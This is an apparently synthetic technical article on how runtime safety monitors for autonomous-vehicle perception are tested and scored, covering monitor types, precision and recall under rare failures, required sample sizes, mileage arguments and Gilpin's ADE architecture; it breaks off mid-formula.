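# Evaluating runtime safety monitors for autonomous vehicles

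## What a runtime monitor does and what it means to test one

A runtime safety monitor is a component that watches a driving system while the car is on the road and raises an alarm when the system's perception, plan or behaviour should not be trusted. Safety engineers have long used such components, under names like "safety kernel" and "safety bag". The newer difficulty is that driving software now relies on neural networks to find pedestrians, lanes and vehicles in sensor data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), gives four reasons why checking these networks before release is not enough. A network learns from examples, so nobody writes a full specification of what it should do. Its outputs are also hard to trace back to causes, the range of possible images is too large to cover, and it can be wrong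 with high confidence.

A monitor is meant to catch some of the problems that other safeguards miss. Whether a test shows that a particular monitor does this depends a good deal on how the tester sets it up.

### The driving system and where a monitor attaches

Engineers usually describe driving software as a chain of four stages. Sensing collects raw data: camera images, radar returns, and distance measurements from LiDAR, a sensor that times pulses of laser light. Perception turns the raw data into an account of what is around the car, where it is and how fast it is moving. Planning picks a path and a speed. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. (Some newer systems merge perception and planning into one network that goes from images to a trajectory.)

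A perception system is made of several modules. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives an example with three: one finds obstacles in LiDAR data, another finds them in camera images, and a third combines the two lists. Planning and control use the combined list, so a mistake in an early module can affect later modules, planning and control.

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h along a city street towards roadworks, where a woman is standing among the traffic cones at the edge of the lane. The camera module detects her but labels her as a traffic cone. The rest of the system works as designed. The planner treats cones as stationary, so the car passes close to her without slowing. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin's 2020 MIT doctoral thesis, used the same mislabelling as a test case.

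A monitor can attach to this chain in several places. Some monitors are built into the network, which learns to estimate how reliable its own output is. Others are separate components that check the network's input, hidden layers or output, or compare the output with another sensor. Changing a built-in monitor means retraining the whole network, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, while a separate safety team can develop an external one later. Traditional monitors sit further down the chain, where they check the car's decisions and often assume that its perception is correct. In the roadworks example, such a monitor would find a car passing a cone at an acceptable distance and raise no alarm.

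### What the human supervises

How much a monitor's alarm matters depends on who else is supervising the vehicle. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere).

At Level 1 the software handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At both levels the driver must supervise, which in the standard means watching the system's performance and correcting it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarizes the driver's role at these levels as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within set conditions and monitors its own performance. The person may look away but must respond when the system issues a "request to intervene", after which the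 system should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Semi-autonomous driving, in which software steers and controls speed while a human supervises or stands ready to take over, covers Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA says Level 3 is not widely available on cars that consumers can buy.

SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which is the ability to notice and respond to an alert without watching for it, as people do with a fire alarm. The person in a Level 3 car needs only to be receptive. At Level 2, an attentive driver may see the woman at the roadworks and brake, however the software has classified her, so a monitor adds a second check. At Level 3, if the monitor gives no warning, there may be nobody else watching the road. If it does give one, the person has to look up, work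 out what is wrong and act. Ferreira and colleagues warn that returning control to a driver can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction. The usual alternative, emergency braking, may be unsafe on a motorway.

### The families of monitor

Monitors have no standard classification. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), an earlier survey, grouped them by whether they use past failures, inconsistencies or uncertainty, while Ferreira and colleagues group them by where they attach. Comparing how each kind would handle the woman labelled as a cone is more useful here.

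The oldest kind of monitor applies fixed rules to measured quantities. One such quantity is time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car closing at 14 metres per second on something 28 metres ahead has two seconds. The monitor fires when this time drops below a threshold. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017, includes a minimum following distance that leaves enough room to stop, after a response delay, even if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. Monitors using rules like these are unlikely to fire while the woman stands beside the lane. If she steps out, the time to collision falls sharply whatever label the car has given her, but this may happen too late to avoid hitting her.

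Uncertainty monitors look for signs that the network is unsure. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and one common measure of doubt, which *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes, is the entropy of those probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the network splits its probability evenly between "pedestrian" and "cone", the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives "cone" 98 per cent, the entropy is about 0.14 bits and the monitor will probably not raise an alarm, even though the label is just as wrong.

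A third family of monitors looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the driving model's training data. One method trains a second network to compress and then rebuild ordinary road images. If the network rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unusual. Such a monitor might fire if the woman wore a reflective suit that rarely appears in the training data, but it would probably not fire if she wore an ordinary coat.

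Consistency checks compare outputs that should agree. For example, the LiDAR may show an object 1.7 metres tall where the camera module reports a cone, or the label may flicker between "cone" and "pedestrian" from one frame to the next. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a variant for driving models that write out their reasoning, which compares that reasoning with the trajectory the model then produces.

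Developers can also train a model to predict failure directly from records of the driving system's past trouble. Ferreira and colleagues cite work on learning from the sequences that led up to past disengagements, when the automation handed over control or the human took it back. Such a predictor might raise an alarm at the roadworks because earlier trips went badly at roadworks, without having to detect anything odd about the woman.

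The last family of monitors uses commonsense knowledge. Gilpin's "reasonableness monitors" take a description of what a subsystem has reported, check it against a store of everyday facts and a set of rules, and return a judgement with a justification. Her usual example is a vision system that reports a mailbox crossing the street. If the woman were labelled a traffic cone, a monitor with the right facts could reject that label because traffic cones are not as tall as adults or, once she moves, because they do not walk. Unlike the other families, this one raises alarms that include a claim a person or another component can check.

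### Errors, failures and the four outcomes of an alarm

Following usage in software engineering, Gilpin distinguishes an error, which is a wrong internal result, from a failure, which is an error that affects the vehicle's behaviour or safety. The camera module makes an error as soon as it labels the woman a "cone". If a correct label would have made the car slow down or move over, the error is also a failure, even if she stays where she is and nobody gets hurt. If the planner would have chosen the same path and speed either way, it is only an error. Ferreira and colleagues give the milder example of a tree detected as a street lamp, which might not change how the car drives.

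Some researchers don't distinguish "failure" from "fault". Antonante and colleagues use both words broadly, so a network that gives a wrong prediction has failed even if it runs without a software bug. The shares of "failures detected" reported in two papers may therefore refer to quite different events.

For any single object or moment, the monitor either sounds or stays silent, and something either is or is not wrong. Taking a wrong label as the thing to detect, there are four outcomes:

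| | Monitor sounds | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The woman carries the label "cone" | Correct alarm | Miss (false negative) |
| A real cone carries the label "cone" | False alarm (false positive) | Correct silence |

A miss leaves the hazard in place. A false alarm reduces availability, the system's ability to do its job, because the car needlessly slows for real cones or keeps handing back control. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, ask that any evaluation include both effects. They note that a false alarm can also reduce safety, for example if the car brakes hard in fast traffic. Neither count is enough alone, because a monitor that always sounds an alarm has no misses and one that never does has no false alarms.

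### What every test has to settle

Those counts can be interpreted only after the tester has defined a failure, chosen where the failures will come from, and set how early the monitor must raise an alarm.

Whether an alarm counts as correct depends on what the test measures. Suppose the woman wears the reflective suit, the network labels her correctly, and the monitor fires because the image is unusual. A test of whether the monitor detects unfamiliar input scores this as a correct alarm, while a test of whether it detects wrong outputs scores it as a false one. Ferreira and colleagues argue for the second kind of test because unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. That seems right, but a wrong output may still be harmless. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement, which is less hazardous than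 many other errors. *Drive the Thoughts* therefore gives each case two labels, one for whether the model's reasoning matches its trajectory and one for whether the trajectory is safe. An alarm on a safe trajectory that doesn't match the reasoning is correct by the first label and false by the second.

Some outputs are not simply right or wrong. A network that predicts a steering angle will always be off by a little, so someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, recommend writing down before deployment what to monitor, what criterion to judge it by, and what will trigger a response. They use "monitor" more broadly than most authors do. One of their examples counts missed detections across a whole fleet.

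Failures to test a monitor on are hard to find. Gilpin notes that people have curated the public driving datasets by hand to make the labels correct, which leaves few errors for a monitor to catch. A tester can swap labels, add noise to images, mix in kinds of object the network never learned, or build a dangerous scene in a simulator, but a manufactured error may lack the traces of a real one. If the experimenter changes "pedestrian" to "cone" in a finished record, the record shows no drop in the network's confidence, so an uncertainty monitor has nothing to detect. A commonsense check on the label works as well as it would on a real error. The method of producing errors can therefore favour one family of monitor over another. Failures from the road avoid this problem, but they are rare and often lack ground truth, meaning a reliable record of what was really there.

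Lead time also matters. It is the time between the alarm and the moment when it becomes too late to act. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres every second, and with firm braking (7 metres per second squared) it also needs about 14 metres to stop. If the woman has stepped into the lane and the alarm sounds when the car is 60 metres away, the lead time is a little over three seconds. An automatic brake needs only a fraction of that, but a person who was reading may need longer. United Nations rules for Level 3 systems require at least ten seconds for the handover, in which this car would travel almost 140 metres. Because the time needed depends on who or what will act on the alarm, a test has to state which it assumes. Antonante and colleagues' idea of reliable monitoring includes giving enough notice to switch to a fail-safe mode or hand over to a human.

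The available evidence answers these questions unevenly. Theory provides the scoring rules and shows how much driving a trustworthy score requires. In tests with inserted errors, experimenters know for certain what went wrong because they put the error there. Recorded driving data and anomaly benchmarks provide many real scenes and let researchers compare monitors on the same material. In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what it sees next, so the tester can find out whether an alarm came in time. Cars on the road provide unstaged failures and some idea of how often they happen. Experiments with people are the only direct evidence on whether drivers do anything better as a result of getting an alarm or an explanation. The closing chapter of Gilpin's thesis, on future work, also raises the idea of evaluating systems on tasks that require explanations. One such test could be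 a joint explanation task, which a human and a machine can complete only by exchanging explanations.

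## How a monitor is scored, and how much testing a score needs

Most published scores for monitors are based on four possible outcomes: a true alarm, a false alarm, a missed failure and correct silence. Recall is the share of failures for which the monitor raises an alarm, and the miss rate is the share it misses. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary moments in which it raises an alarm. Precision is the share of its alarms that are true.

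$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{correct alarms}+\text{misses}}$$

$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms}+\text{correct silences}}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{correct alarms}+\text{false alarms}}$$

Many monitors compute a number, such as the entropy of the network's label probabilities, and raise an alarm when that number passes a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both recall and the false alarm rate. The ROC curve plots these two rates against each other for every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher number than a randomly chosen ordinary moment, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

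### What happens when failures are rare

Suppose a tester cuts a long record of driving into one-second windows, and something is wrong in one window out of every 10,000. The monitor has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, which would look excellent in most papers. A million windows, or about 278 hours of driving, give these counts:

| | Monitor sounds | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
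| Failure | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No failure | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, a precision of about 1%. Someone in the car would hear a false alarm roughly every 100 seconds and experience a real failure about once every three hours.

With recall $r$, false alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$ (the share of windows in which something is wrong), the general formula is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

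Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would still be 1% if the monitor caught all 100 failures. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of what it was.

The AUC doesn't reflect this problem, because neither recall nor the false alarm rate depends on how common failures are. Joining this monitor's point on the ROC plot to the two corners with straight lines already gives an area of 0.97. Precision does depend on the base rate, but it will look too high if the test set contains too many failures. If half the test windows were failures, the same monitor would have a precision of 99%. Accuracy is even more misleading, since a monitor that never sounds is right in 99.99% of windows and this one in only 99%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle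 Software*, note that ROC curves can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other, and give this as a reason to add precision-recall curves. Those curves help only if the test set has a realistic base rate or the tester corrects for the difference. The same correction matters for tests with inserted errors.

A monitor with 1% precision can still be useful. An alarm raises the probability that something is wrong from 0.01% to about 1%, which may be enough reason to save the sensor data or ease off the throttle, but is a poor reason to brake hard on a motorway.

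### Choosing the threshold and the window

Raising the threshold means fewer alarms but more missed failures. Suppose a higher threshold in the example cuts recall to 60% and the false alarm rate to 0.01%. The monitor gives 60 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 38% of its alarms are correct, but it misses 40 failures instead of five. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a miss or a needless alarm does, and on what the alarm makes the car do. Testers can't use the AUC to choose between the settings because it covers every threshold, including many that nobody would install in a car. If testers pick the threshold that works best on the test failures, the score partly reflects their knowledge of those failures and may overstate how well the monitor works.

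The tester must also decide how close to a failure an alarm has to come to count as correct. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested a monitor that could trigger emergency braking in a simulated car. They recorded drives that ended in crashes, then replayed each one with the monitor switched on. An alarm could make the car brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, and any earlier alarm counted as false. They based the two-second limit on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the time needed to detect the hazard and the braking distance.

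They defined a monitor's coverage as the number of crashes it prevented divided by the number that would have happened without it. Coverage is stricter than recall, since a monitor that detects the obstacle but doesn't stop the car in time gets no credit. The two-second rule is also strict, because an alarm that sounds 2.5 seconds before the crash and then stops counts as a false alarm, and the crash counts as not prevented. With a three-second window, the same alarm could have counted as a success.

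A very long window, by contrast, credits a monitor for alarms that coincide with failures by chance. A monitor that fires at random in 1% of seconds has about a 2% chance of firing at least once in a two-second window and a 26% chance in a 30-second one, so under the longer window it would appear to detect about a quarter of all failures. Anyone comparing two monitors therefore needs the same window for both, and it helps to know what a random monitor with the same false alarm rate would score.

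A monitor's score also depends on what the tester counts. Suppose a wrong label lasts two seconds, the camera delivers ten frames a second, and the monitor raises an alarm on one frame. Its recall is 5% if the tester counts every frame, but 100% if the whole error counts as one event. Salako and Muhammad count each decision the monitor makes to allow or block the car's next action, rather than each camera or LiDAR reading.

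Salako and Muhammad also describe why a monitor's interventions are hard to judge. Later data can show whether the monitor was right to allow an action, but an intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. The tester has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, which is why Terrosi and colleagues replayed recorded drives. On public roads, the reconstruction must also include how other drivers would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such a simulation may not be definitive, and their calculations leave out uncertainty about whether decisions were labelled correctly.

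### Scoring the consequences

Recall rises by the same amount whether a monitor catches a pedestrian labelled as a cone or a tree labelled as a street lamp. Guerin and colleagues propose scoring a monitor by what happens to the vehicle afterwards, which requires the tester to state how much each outcome matters.

Let $f$ be the perception model, $m$ the monitor, and $f^*$ an ideal model that is always right. After the model processes the sensor input $x_t$ at time $t$, the car and its surroundings pass through a series of states $z_{t+1}, z_{t+2}, \dots$ until the drive ends at time $T$. The tester gives each state a safety reward $r^S$, which is low for a collision, and a mission reward $r^M$, which is high when the car is getting on with its journey. The safety return and mission return of a prediction are the sums of the rewards that follow it:

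$$R^{S}_{f}(x_t)=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^{S}(z_k \mid f(x_t)) \qquad R^{M}_{f}(x_t)=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^{M}(z_k \mid f(x_t))$$

Adding a monitor changes what the car does next, and so changes both returns. Three scores follow, where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the situations the car may meet, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$\text{Safety Gain}=\mathbb{E}\left[R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x)-R^{S}_{f}(x)\right]$$

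$$\text{Residual Hazard}=\mathbb{E}\left[R^{S}_{f^*}(x)-R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x)\right]$$

$$\text{Availability Cost}=\mathbb{E}\left[R^{M}_{f}(x)-R^{M}_{(f,m)}(x)\right]$$

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the hazard that remains compared with perfect perception. They add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. Availability cost is the progress lost because of the monitor. Testers cannot compute every possible future, so they approximate the returns and average them over a labelled test set.

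The simplest approximation gives a prediction a safety return of 0 if it is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. It gives a mission return of 0 if the prediction is correct and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. Safety gain divided by the share of wrong predictions is then recall, residual hazard divided by the same share is the miss rate, and availability cost divided by the share of correct predictions is the false alarm rate.

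An invented example shows the effect of other approximations. A network mislabels 100 of 1,000 images, of which 20 are pedestrians labelled as cones and 80 are trees labelled as street lamps. The monitor raises an alarm on 10 of the pedestrian errors, 60 of the tree errors and 90 of the 900 correct labels.

| Assumption | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrong label is equally dangerous | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
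| Only the pedestrian errors are dangerous, and any other alarm is needless | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| As in the row above, and each needless alarm causes hard braking that costs 0.1 of safety return | −0.005 | 0.025 | 0.150 |

The monitor raises the same alarms in all three rows. Under the first assumption, it removes 70% of the hazard. Under the second, it removes half, and 150 of its 160 alarms are needless. Under the third, the car is safer without it.

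Guerin and colleagues tried the scores on three applications, each with two sets of assumptions. One application was image classification, using small pictures of animals and vehicles, some with altered brightness. They compared a monitor built on the classifier's own internal features with one built on a separate network trained to compress and rebuild images. They set both thresholds to reject 30% of the training images. With the model's errors as the target, the separate network had the higher safety gain (0.184 against 0.074) but about twice the availability cost (0.304 against 0.154). Converting these scores back into rates shows that the classifier-based monitor raised an alarm on about 23% of wrong predictions and about 23% of correct ones, no better than chance. With altered brightness as the target, the separate network had a much higher safety gain than the classifier-based monitor.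 The gap between detecting unfamiliar input and detecting failure also appears in anomaly benchmarks.

The driving application used a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and an emergency brake. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the experimenters disturbed the camera image with effects such as smoke, rain, sun flare or missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or if detections appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

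The monitor scored well on detection errors but much worse on what happened to the car. On detection errors, it had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065, which corresponds to a recall of about 76%. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents but cut availability by 80%, because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

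The remaining application was a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. The monitor re-examined each candidate site at full image resolution and rejected those containing a road or building. It removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on the unsafe sites it rejected, but only about a third when scored on where the drone actually landed (a safety gain of 0.108 against a residual hazard of 0.212). The first score ignored false alarms, which can be dangerous because if the monitor rejects the only good site, the drone's last resort is to stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it is.

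In both vehicle applications, the ordinary classifier score was more favorable. Two applications are too few to show that this always happens, and the monitors were built to demonstrate the scores rather than to perform well. But the results show that a good detection score is weak evidence that a monitor reduces accidents until someone has worked out what the vehicle does after an alarm.

The framework relies on the tester's judgement to set the rewards, and its scores hold only for the model and conditions tested. The average also has to reflect how often each situation occurs on the road, and a simulation in which 15% of runs end in an accident is far from matching those frequencies. For the monitor in the earlier example, the simplest approximation gives a safety gain of 0.000095 and an availability cost of about 0.01. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how many needless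 alarms one prevented failure justifies.

### How many failures a test needs

A score also has to be based on enough failures. If a monitor catches 19 of 20 failures, its measured recall is 95%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 75% to almost 100%.

The calculation is easiest when the monitor misses nothing. Suppose its true miss rate is $q$, and the test contains $n$ independent failures, meaning that the result on one does not change the odds on the next. The chance of catching all of them is

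$$(1-q)^n$$

A tester who wants to claim a miss rate below 5% has to make it unlikely that a worse monitor would pass. At 95% confidence, a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 5% should have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of failures, a test needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or 59, failures without a miss. For a miss rate below 1%, replacing 0.95 with 0.99 in the denominator gives 299. Three divided by the miss rate approximates both numbers. If the monitor misses one failure, the requirements rise to 93 and 473 failures.

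The monitor in the earlier example would encounter one failure in every 10,000 seconds. Collecting 59 failures would take about 164 hours of driving, and collecting 299 would take about 830 hours. Finding the failures the monitor missed is harder than the driving, because they are hidden among almost a million windows in which it raised no alarm. If the tester looks only at moments when an alarm sounded, every failure in the test will be one the monitor caught, and its measured recall will be 100% however many it missed.

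False alarms are much easier to study than misses because ordinary driving is plentiful. About 30,000 independent windows without a false alarm, or a little over eight hours of driving at one second per window, are enough to claim a false alarm rate below 0.01%. A test can measure a monitor's false alarm rate precisely and still reveal little about its misses.

### When the failures are near copies

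The numbers 59 and 299 apply only if the failures are independent, and in driving data they often aren't. Fifty-nine consecutive frames of the same woman at the same roadworks are closer to one failure than to 59, because a monitor that catches her in the first frame will probably catch her in the next. Much the same is true of copies of one scene with small changes in brightness.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of clustering, due to the statistician Klotz, for software that either succeeds or fails at each test. It can be applied to a monitor by counting a miss as the software's failure. The model adds one quantity to the miss rate $q$, the probability $\lambda$ that one miss is followed by another. The chance of a perfect result on $n$ failures in a row becomes

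$$(1-q)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,q}{1-q}\right)^{n-1}$$

When $\lambda$ equals $q$, a miss makes the next one no more likely, and the formula reduces to the independent case. As $\lambda$ rises, misses come in longer runs with longer stretches of success between them. Setting the expression to 5% or less gives the number of failures needed:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | To claim a miss rate below 5% | To claim a miss rate below 1% |
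|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 59 | 299 |
| 50% | 112 | 591 |
| 90% | 559 | 2,956 |
| 100% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The test in the last row has only one independent result, so a monitor that misses 5% of scenes would have a 95% chance of a perfect score, however many frames the tester took from the scene.

There are good reasons to expect failures to cluster on the road. In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that causes a vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. They found that ignoring such links does not always make a reliability claim too optimistic, but can make it far too optimistic.

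They also found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, a growing run of successes can eventually lower that confidence. A very long run could come from a good system or from a bad one in a stretch of easy conditions. The practical remedy is to collect failures from different places, days and causes, and to count scenes instead of frames. The tester still has to judge how different two scenes must be to count separately.

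### What the log has to record

Testers sometimes combine misses and false alarms into a single count of wrong decisions. Salako and Muhammad studied how this affects confidence in a monitor. They imagined an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the monitor meets a very demanding accuracy target, and who becomes 95% sure of a slightly looser bound after a long run without errors. They then supposed that the monitor makes one mistake, and calculated how many further correct decisions the assessor needs to get back to 95%, using the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the starting evidence.

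The number of further correct decisions needed depended heavily on whether the log recorded the type of mistake. In one case, after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knew the type needed roughly 10 trillion more, while one who knew only that something had gone wrong needed about a thousandth as many. If the assessor knew the type but could not put a minimum on the probability of each kind of mistake, no number of correct decisions was enough. These figures are illustrative and far beyond any real test. The important finding is that the less detailed log gave the more optimistic answer, even with a method designed to be cautious.

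Their analysis bounds the total probability of a wrong decision, so it is less useful to anyone interested mainly in misses. In one of their examples, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two misses, an error rate of 0.008%. If only one decision in 10,000 required an alarm, the log would contain five such cases, and two misses would mean a recall of 60%. A useful log therefore also records how many real failures there were.

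### Why road mileage alone is not enough

The arithmetic behind the 59 failures also underlies a well-known argument about testing whole vehicles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is an independent trial, the formula for a perfect result gives

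$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a death. Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation for injuries and crashes, and for tests in which some failures occur. All their figures below are for 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

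| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure a rate like that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all reached their estimates of billions of miles with a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is fair for the lower rows of the table, but the 275 million figure doesn't depend on the approximation.

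The argument is weaker for common events than for rare ones, and some fleets have since driven far enough to measure injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. That is 841 fewer, which implies about 185 crashes, compared with a little over 1,000 for the benchmark. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. That is 55 fewer, which implies only about three actual crashes. These are the company's own figures, and they describe the whole vehicle, so they don't measure how often a monitor inside it failed to raise an alarm when it should have.

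The mileage needed to test a monitor depends on how often the error it is meant to catch occurs. If a dangerous wrong label appears once in 1,000 miles, collecting 299 of them takes about 300,000 miles. If it appears once in a million miles, collecting them takes about 300 million, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's estimate for the vehicle itself.

### A Bayesian reply

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) objected in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier mileage calculations ignore everything known about a vehicle before it reaches the road. Their method starts with a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the developers have met their safety target. It then considers every probability distribution that fits this belief and gives the lowest confidence that any of them supports after the test.

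Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for RAND's example. Let $\varepsilon$ be a target 100 times safer than human drivers, $p$ the human death rate, and $\theta$ the confidence before testing that the vehicle meets the target. In the worst case, the vehicle either just meets the target or is just worse than human drivers. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver is

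$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With $\theta$ at 90%, this reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With $\theta$ at 10%, it takes 476 million. RAND's 95% confidence means that an unsafe vehicle would pass the test at most 5% of the time, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this vehicle is safe, given what the assessor believed beforehand.

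The saving in miles also disappears once deaths occur. RAND calculated that showing a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, over which a vehicle with that rate would cause about 43 deaths. With 43 deaths, the cautious Bayesian method needs about 79 billion miles to support the same claim, even if the assessor began 90% confident that the vehicle was 100 times safer than a human driver.

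The reply makes good use of earlier evidence, but the smaller mileage is justified only if the 90% confidence is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come partly from simple safety subsystems, including monitors, that engineers can verify more thoroughly than a neural network. But if a vehicle relies on its monitor, an assessor can't use the monitor as a reason for 90% confidence without first knowing how many failures it misses.

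Software updates add to the difficulty. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that road tests support a reliability claim only for the version that did the driving. Zhao and colleagues relax this restriction if the assessor has reason to think a new version is no worse. After 69 million miles without a death on the old version, an assessor who is 99% sure of this needs about 19 million more on the new one. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor strongly believed the old version met the safety target but has only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

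A tester could avoid most of this driving by measuring how often the driving software gets into danger, measuring the monitor's miss rate separately in simulation, and multiplying the two. If danger arises once in 100,000 miles and the monitor misses 1% of cases, the estimate is one accident in 10 million miles, and neither measurement requires driving nearly that far. Terrosi and colleagues warn that the multiplication is unsafe when the driving software changes, because the monitor's miss rate depends on the kinds of danger that software gets into.

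## Tests with errors inserted by hand

Inserting errors by hand is the quickest way to get enough failures to measure a monitor's miss rate without driving millions of miles. It also removes the need to search the log for missed failures. Gilpin tested a monitor this way twice, once on a reconstruction of a fatal crash and once on thousands of altered objects in recorded driving data. The monitor was a whole architecture called Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE).

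### How ADE reaches a verdict

A machine with many parts can fail because one part goes wrong, or because parts that each work properly fail to communicate. Gilpin designed ADE to catch both kinds of failure. She modelled it on committees in human organisations, whose members see each other's work and can correct a colleague's bad work or complain about a bad supervisor.

She applied the idea to a simplified self-driving car with three subsystems: vision, LiDAR, and "tactics", which covers braking, steering and power. ADE first translates each subsystem's output into a common symbolic language made up of triples, such as (object 4, has size, large). Vision already outputs words such as "pedestrian". LiDAR outputs a cloud of points, so a program finds edges in the cloud and estimates each object's size, position and movement. Another program summarises the log of messages between the car's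 mechanical parts, for example as "speed fast" and "direction forward".

A reasonableness monitor then checks each subsystem's statements separately, looking for a rule that allows the verdict "reasonable". One of Gilpin's rules accepts a report of a moving object if the object is an animal. If no rule leads to "reasonable", the verdict is "unreasonable", so a gap in the monitor's knowledge can produce the same verdict as a mistake by the subsystem. Each verdict comes with the triples that support it.

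Gilpin intends an "unreasonable" verdict to reduce the weight given to a subsystem's output without discarding it. If the vision subsystem labels the same object a vehicle, then a bicycle, then unknown, the labels cannot all be right, but something is probably there.

The last component, the explanation synthesizer, settles disagreements. It uses a fixed order of priorities: passenger safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort, and efficiency. For a given priority, it works backwards from the goal ("the passenger is safe") to build a tree of the conditions that would make the goal true. It then checks the tree against the triples from all the subsystems for a condition that the evidence contradicts. The tree records the reasons, so an engineer can ask afterwards which evidence led to the conclusion and what would have changed it. Gilpin implemented only the top priority, passenger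 safety.

### The passenger-safety rule

Under Gilpin's rule, the passenger is safe if the car keeps the same speed and direction from one moment to the next and no threatening object is present at either moment. A threat is a large, moving object near the car. Let $s$ and $t$ be states, $v$ a velocity and $x$ an object. With the notation slightly tidied, the two rules are

$$\forall s,t,v:\ \big[\text{moving}(\text{self},v,s)\wedge\text{successor}(t,s)\wedge\text{moving}(\text{self},v,t)\wedge\nexists x\,(\text{threat}(x,s)\vee\text{threat}(x,t))\big]\Rightarrow\text{safe}(\text{passenger})$$

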